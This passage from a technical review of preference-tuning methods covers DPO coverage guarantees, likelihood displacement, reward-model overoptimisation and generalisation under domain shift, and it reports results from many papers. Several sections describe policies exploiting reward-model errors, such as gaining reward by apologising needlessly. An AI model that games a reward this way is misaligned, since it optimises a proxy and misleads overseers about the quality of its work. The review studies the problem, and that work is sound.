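The leakage example is an instance of the negative result. The proof of the guarantee uses the fact that a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy can therefore fall short under the true reward only if the implicit reward is too low on the best policy's responses or too high on the DPO policy's own responses. Neither set of responses is drawn from the reference policy. The mean squared error on pairs of these responses is at most $C^2$ times the error on pairs from the reference policy, and taking the square root gives $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Song and colleagues need only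 the weaker KL-ball coverage for reinforcement learning on a reward model with bounded scores.

Neither result predicts much about a particular training run. The value is $-\infty$ only when the reference probability is exactly zero, and with $10^{-40}$ it is finite. The guarantee is useless in practice for long text because $C$ is so large. For the short summaries discussed earlier, guaranteeing a loss of no more than about one reward point would require a root-mean-square error of around $10^{-249}$. The error condition also favours DPO. A policy that produces C 99% of the time and splits the rest between A and B still has a DPO loss of 0.693, though its implicit rewards are off by 0.46.

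The negative result also shows only that a bad policy exists among those with a small error, not that training finds it. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, say it is unclear whether DPO can produce such a policy. It doesn't in the simplest setting, where each of the three responses has its own score, a softmax converts the scores to probabilities (by exponentiating them and dividing by the total), and training uses ordinary gradient descent. Each update raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and C's score never changes. When the labels are evenly split, the average update at the reference policy is zero, so the policy doesn't change. In a language model, however, responses share parameters, and leakage in practice depends on how they share them.

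More data would eventually remove the ambiguity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum if the data source gives every response a positive probability. A response with probability $10^{-40}$ meets this condition, but a developer would need about $10^{40}$ samples to expect to see it once. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem, which it calls likelihood underdetermination, to training on samples rather than the full distribution, where the loss has an equivalent form that includes a term for the absolute probabilities of responses.

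DPO can also fail in milder conditions than the theorem considers, even when every response has nonzero probability and the data cover the best one very well. Barla and colleagues simulated three responses, with the best making up 93% of the data and the others 4% and 3%. The global coverage constant was only about 33, but DPO still did worse than methods that treat rarely seen responses with caution. Barla and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage of the two inferior responses.

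Full coverage doesn't guarantee success either if the policy can't represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1 respectively, so making the response worth 2 more likely makes the response worth 3 less likely. Suppose nearly all pairs compare the responses worth 2 and 1. DPO fits those labels by raising $\theta$, and at $\beta = 10$ the probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to about 30.1% while average reward drops from 2 to 1.97. If most pairs include the best response, DPO lowers $\theta$, which makes that response more likely. Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because this policy can't reach a small reward error. Language models are much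 less restricted, with billions of parameters, but they too have far fewer parameters than possible responses.

### When both responses should become less likely

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. This looks like leakage, but it can be exactly what a correct method would do. The formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{r^*(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)}{\beta}\Big),$$

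so a response should become more likely only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$. This threshold is a kind of average reward under the reference policy that gives extra weight to high rewards, and it moves towards the best available reward as $\beta$ shrinks. A labeller may prefer one mediocre answer to another, and both should then lose probability to better answers that aren't in the data.

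Song and colleagues illustrate this with their three-response example of feature coverage. They print the reward weights as $[10,1]$, but this makes $(1,0)$ the best response, and the data already contain it. The argument works with $[1,10]$. Starting from a uniform policy with $\beta = 1$, and assuming that the labels reveal the reward difference exactly, the result is:

| Features | In the data | True reward | Probability before | Probability after |
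| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1,0)$ | Yes | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | Yes | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| $(0,1)$ | No | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The threshold here is 8.9, so even the chosen response should become less likely. DPO finds the best response without seeing it because the policy must extrapolate linearly from the two covered responses. But neither the training data nor the loss distinguishes this case from one in which reward peaks at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and the unseen response is terrible. In that case, DPO would give the terrible response a probability of 0.989.

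When responses share no features, there is no trend to extend to the unseen ones. Yet in Song and colleagues' simulation of 500 unrelated responses, the half missing from the data still gained probability on average. This result depends on details of the training set-up as well as on missing coverage. If each response has its own softmax score, all responses start out equally likely, and training uses ordinary gradient descent, the scores of the covered responses spread out while their average stays fixed. This increases their total weight, because raising one score adds more weight than lowering another by the same amount removes, so the unseen half would lose probability. The rise in the simulation must therefore come from some other part of the set-up, such as how the policy turned its parameters into probabilities.

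*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to one way DPO can make responses outside the data more likely. As the rejected response's probability falls, the loss becomes steeper with respect to that probability (not the score). Training can then take more probability from the rejected response than it gives to the chosen one, and the difference goes to responses outside the data.

For long text, even removing the exact strings in the dataset entirely would free almost no probability for other responses. The chosen flea summary in the earlier example had a log-probability of −42, or a chance of about $6\times10^{-19}$. DPO has a larger effect because similar texts also become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found this on held-out test data, where chosen and rejected responses that the model hadn't trained on became much less likely after DPO.

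### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the usual term, "likelihood displacement", for when training reduces the preference loss but also reduces the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

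Their simplest experiments trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single prompt, which contained a statement. The model had to respond with one token saying whether it agreed. The table gives averages over ten random prompts, at the point in training where the chosen token's probability had fallen furthest.

| Model | Chosen token, rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
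| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Included "Yes" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes". Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples, or the initial supervised stage. But these experiments used one example with single-token responses, and displacement also appeared in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

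The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's own output vector. An update that favours "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". Whatever the two output vectors have in common, such as a component for negation, cancels out in the subtraction.

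In a one-dimensional example, "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, and an update of that size changes each token's score by 0.5 times its position, or −0.75, −0.5 and +0.5. If the probabilities start at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they become 0.03, 0.73 and 0.23. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the label required, but both become less likely while "Yes" becomes more likely. The same extension of a trend found the best response in Song and colleagues' example, where the reward kept rising in the direction of the update, but here the next token in that direction has the opposite meaning.

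For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two responses. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivation assumes that those vectors can be trained freely and that training steps are infinitely small. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions, so Razin and colleagues tested the score directly. They sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities rose in the groups with low scores and fell in the groups with higher scores, with larger falls as the scores increased. Two simpler measures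 of similarity, the number of edits separating the texts and the similarity of their final vectors, did not predict displacement.

Training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were labelled as preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

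In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Such a pair shows which refusal is better, but not whether refusing is better than complying. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped just as they had with the full data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal, the refusal rate rose.

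These responses were on-policy at the start of training, so a mismatch between the model and the data source can't have caused the failure. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Here the contrast within each pair mattered more than whether the responses came from the model itself.

Later work has broadly supported the link with similar pairs, but has also found other causes and other responses that gain the lost probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and observed the probabilities of both responses falling as probability concentrated on outputs in which the model was already confident. A softmax makes this likely because lowering the score of one response raises the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion, so the responses that were already common gain the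 most. In the leakage example, by contrast, a response with almost no reference probability takes most of the total.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that it shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution late in training, and suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues themselves think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there. Displacement is riskier in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found DPO harmful on such tasks. Displacement may also be absent from many current training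 runs, because adding a supervised term for the chosen response can largely suppress it, as *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports for its own objective.

### Distribution shift in Xu and colleagues' experiments

Xu and colleagues supplemented their three-response example with a small simulation. They trained networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting towards them.

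They then ran a larger test with Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The model had first been trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from a different source. Models released with SafeRLHF scored the results.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
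| DPO after further supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the gain from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller distribution shift between the reference policy and the data. That is plausible, but the extra supervised training also included many safe answers, which could make the model safer by itself. Razin and colleagues' results help explain the next two rows, where the cause is different. Pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe contain no contrast in safety, and removing them helped, just as filtering out pairs of two refusals did. Removing pairs of two safe responses also greatly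 reduced helpfulness, since those were the pairs in which the labels favoured it. In the iterative runs, the policy generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them, so those runs changed the source of both the responses and the labels.

DPO did worse on programming contests. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, a dataset of competition problems. For each test problem, each model wrote 1,000 programs and could submit ten. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, and Xu and colleagues saw it produce many meaningless fragments of code. Of their results, this one is closest to the leakage example.

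The models in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) are long out of date, but the paper's interpretation remains common. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey from October 2026, still attributes DPO's weaker results to limited coverage and to a mismatch between the model's outputs and its data. Xu and colleagues' own results on APPS, another programming benchmark, fit that explanation less well. DPO trained on programs the model had written itself, with nearly perfect labels from test cases, and used a correct program from the dataset when all of the model's attempts failed. The 34-billion-parameter model still solved only 34.2% of the introductory problems in five attempts, compared with 38.6% before DPO and 44.4% with PPO.

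## What happens when the policy moves beyond the reward model's data

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning scores the policy's own responses, but the usual pipeline freezes the reward model after one round of training on static pairs. Each update makes high-scoring responses more common, so the policy moves away from the kinds of response that labellers compared.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as distribution shift. Unless the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, the parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses differ from those that best fit the current policy's. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would not remove this difference.

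### How training selects the reward model's errors

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of response more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The starting policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If this feature is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest.

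A test on the starting policy's responses would hardly reveal the problem. The reward model ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly, because nearly all of them compare the first response with the second. But here is what happens to the best policy under this reward as the KL penalty gets weaker:

| Penalty strength β | Probability of third response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
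| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mainly shifts from the second response to the first, and true quality rises. In the next stage, called overoptimisation, the third response becomes dominant and true quality collapses, although the learned reward keeps rising.

Real reward models pick up such features too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against it can gain reward by apologising, even when the apology doesn't help the reader.

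### What bounded rewards guarantee

Song and colleagues prove that the KL penalty limits this drift if the reward model's scores are bounded. Let every score lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises average score minus the penalty. The reference policy is also a candidate and pays no penalty, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r].$$

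The two average scores differ by at most $2R'$, so $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R'/\beta$. The data therefore only have to cover policies within that KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As in the guarantee for DPO, the shortfall is at most a small multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but here $C$ only has to bound the density ratios of these policies.

DPO gets no such guarantee because its implicit reward has no upper limit. Assuming bounded rewards is reasonable for reinforcement learning because developers often clip or normalise a separate reward model's scores. Song and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a sufficiently extreme score on a response outside the data's coverage would make reinforcement learning fail too.

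Take $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The bound is 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. That is a lot of room: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate that picking the best of 60,000 samples moves a policy only about 10 nats. Smaller values of $\beta$ quickly make the guarantee useless:

| β | Bound on KL divergence | Possible ratio within that bound, for a response given half the time | Largest possible ratio for the exact optimum |
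| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | About 110 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | $5\times10^{17}$ | $5\times10^{8}$ |
| 0.05 | 40 | $10^{35}$ | $2\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.01 | 200 | $10^{174}$ | $7\times10^{86}$ |

The last column is smaller because the theorem's constant has to cover every policy in the KL ball, whereas training targets one particular policy. The formula for the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)/Z$, which can't exceed $\exp(2R'/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gibberish response with a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ therefore has a probability of at most $5\times10^{-32}$ under the optimum, however much the reward model overrates it within its bounds. The leaked DPO policy in the earlier example gave such a response a probability of 63%. Once $\beta$ drops below about 0.022, the factor can exceed $10^{40}$, and the bound no longer rules out a high probability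 for the gibberish response.

Avoiding gibberish is also much easier than guaranteeing quality. Even with the smaller ratios, and ignoring constant factors, limiting the shortfall to one reward point requires the reward model to have a root-mean-square error of about 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ and $2\times10^{-9}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. No reward model trained on noisy labels has an error close to $2\times10^{-9}$. Song and colleagues suspect that this pipeline needs data covering more than the best policy's responses, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have very large density ratios.

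### Overoptimisation with a separate reward model

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation without paying for human labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter OpenAI reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

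The gold score rose and then fell under both methods, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods, and for a given $a$, a larger $b$ makes the decline start sooner. The peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for PPO. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

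Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

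The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't improve its responses at that distance. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, since PPO diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

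Noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, and the true reward is normally distributed too. Selecting responses with a proxy score one point higher then raises the true reward by half a point on average, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where patterns it has learned, such as a preference for longer responses, stop holding. The evidence for a coverage problem is indirect because they did not vary coverage separately. Their gold model also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

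### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no frozen reward model to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO, which uses a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, and tested each of the three at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

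Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose KL limits, the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data once, so the decline didn't require repeated passes over the same pairs. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit them about equally well. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline.

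The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no correlation with summary quality for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly related, but this was entirely due to model size. A developer who watches validation accuracy on static pairs could therefore miss when the policy starts to get worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the many policies that fit a finite dataset equally well. To test whether training can reach the bad ones, they trained a small recurrent network on the chosen sequence in a toy problem with three choices at each step, then applied each method to a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. This is stronger evidence than a proof that bad policies exist, but the toy network is much simpler than a language model.

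### What newer work adds

The early studies left open how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a model in which each response's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, no policy can gain more than

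$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from coverage. At most $2M$ responses appear in $M$ comparisons, and the labels carry no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Past a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't add to the guaranteed gain and risks exploiting errors.

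Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They added prompts to increase the dataset size, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ growth explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for linear growth in $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the dataset from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%.

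There are two reasons for caution in applying this to trained policies. First, the test prompts were new, so every gain came from generalisation between responses, which the theory reduces to a single number, $p$. Second, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy. With best-of-$n$, this moved the policy at most 8 nats from the reference, whereas the DPO-trained summarisers in Song and colleagues' experiments had moved 45 to 69 nats.

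Other work examines where the reward model needs to be accurate. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) requires coverage only along a single path of policies, between the optimum for the learned score and the optimum for the true one, rather than over a whole KL ball. It also cites earlier work that found that the damage from reward model errors occurs among the highest-reward responses, which the base model rarely produces.

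An imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error does no harm if it is the same in every score. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis in which quality can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

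Some rewards remain accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on tasks with an answer key, using scores from a judge model that had not seen the key. Across the 25,600 samples in each run, the average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking. But correctness is a more stable target than human preference, and 100 steps may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit the judge's errors. For preference rewards, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes overoptimisation as the expected result once a policy moves beyond a fixed reward model's training data, and points to methods that update the reward model during training.

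### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

A separate (explicit) reward model and DPO's implicit reward can be trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same loss. They then differ only in that the explicit model scores a response by applying a linear layer to its representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward uses the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

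*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained on chat and instruction data. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, close to a tie. On five other preference datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at worst.

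Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they switched the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers for GPT-4 to compare. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The choice of reward also affected the trained policy when they used each one to label a Gemma-2B model's new responses over two further rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

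A likely reason is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

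Their analysis explains how this can happen. An update to the explicit model's linear layer raises the score of any response whose representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Paraphrases of the chosen response have similar representations, so their scores rise too. In a language model, the possible tokens at each position share a fixed total probability, so making the chosen wording more likely can make an equivalent wording less likely. This analysis holds the internal representations fixed, whereas the displacement experiments described earlier depended on them changing. Training a full model involves both effects, and they may work against each other.

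The advantage disappeared in one of the larger tests, which averaged six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations of it | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
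| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When models trained on UltraFeedback judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward was ten points more accurate than the explicit one. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Both kinds were near chance when trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, so the implicit reward doesn't have a general advantage on new subjects. A policy that drifts during training mostly responds to familiar kinds of request in new wordings, which is closer to the paraphrase tests. The explicit model is more accurate on those tests, but its accuracy still fell by nearly nine points on UltraFeedback.

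Razin and colleagues also found evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. On new networks, the implicit reward identified 99.3% of them correctly, although the same model couldn't generate a single correct route.

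### Weak-to-strong reward models under preference shift

In the weak-to-strong approach, a small model labels the data that a larger model learns from. The small model stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reward models trained this way work on preference datasets they haven't seen. The study used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, a small Llama or Qwen model learned from the original labels on half of the training data, then relabelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student.

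These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small teacher, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on every dataset, but was barely better than chance on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. As a remedy, Le and colleagues propose anchoring, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. Anchoring helped in most settings, but a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 still did worse than its small teacher on Anthropic's pairs.

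Across all the transfers to new datasets, the ordinary student was 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on the target dataset's own labels. Better labels would have closed little of this gap, since only 1.15 points came from the weak teacher and 5.22 remained when the student was trained on the source dataset's original labels. In most of these cases, then, the preferences of one dataset's labellers were a limited guide to those of another's.

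Le and colleagues warn that their tests mix several shifts. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its chosen responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The datasets also differ in who or what wrote the responses and in how labellers judged them. The 5.22 points therefore can't be attributed to response coverage or any other single cause. They were also measured on fixed test pairs, not on responses from a policy that could have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

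## Gaps in tasks, domains and the people who gave the labels

A dataset can cover the responses to its own prompts well and still have no examples from the situations in which people use the model. The reward models described above were less accurate on pairs from another dataset, but developers mostly care about the policy. A model tuned on Reddit posts may or may not write better news summaries, and one that learned to behave well in chat may behave differently once it has tools.

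### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA-7B on the TL;DR data and then had it summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. PPO beat supervised training on both kinds of text, and picking the best of 16 samples with the reward model beat PPO. All three methods did worse on the news articles, by similar amounts.

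The reward model probably did not cause the drop. It predicted 75.8% of human choices on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, where labellers agreed with each other less. Best-of-16's performance also fell exactly as much as that of the supervised model it sampled from, so Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues attribute the whole drop to that model's weaker summaries. The reward model transferred much better than those trained on HelpSteer3, whose accuracy on Anthropic's pairs was near chance. One likely reason is that Stiennon and colleagues collected both sets of summary comparisons, with similar criteria.

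The common claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training is based mainly on the study's other task, instruction-following. On that task, the PPO model lost less performance than the supervised model on instructions with several dependent steps, but not on an easier set of new instructions. However, the PPO model's 16 summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and diversity, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model.

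*An Empirical Study of Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news transfer with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It added a transfer from engineering questions to cooking questions, using Reddit's own votes as preferences, and another from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. It tested supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and three offline methods: DPO; KTO, which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference policy. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and answers against human-written ones.

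These are the results for Llama when all of its training data came from Reddit:

| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. The news results give little support for that conclusion, because DPO, GRPO and PPO improved the supervised model's news summaries by similar amounts (22.0, 22.7 and 23.6 points). Their gaps differ because DPO also made the Reddit summaries much better, while GRPO hardly changed them and PPO made them worse. The gap was already 29 points before any training, so DPO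 did not cause most of its 31.8-point gap.

Transfer was clearly weaker when Llama was trained without the supervised stage. DPO then raised the Reddit win rate by 40 points but the news win rate by only 22, which left a gap of 46.9 points between them. KTO raised the Reddit win rate by 34 points and the news win rate by 25.

A small gap between win rates on Reddit and news summaries can be misleading, as OLMo's results show. When OLMo was trained with DPO on Reddit data alone, the gap was about one point, with or without a supervised stage. But without that stage, its Reddit win rate was 41.1%, slightly below the base model's 41.8%, so there was no improvement to transfer to news. When the supervised stage used both Reddit and news summaries, DPO on the same Reddit pairs gave win rates of 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap grew to 20.9 points, even though the news win rate was far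 above the base model's 39.1%.

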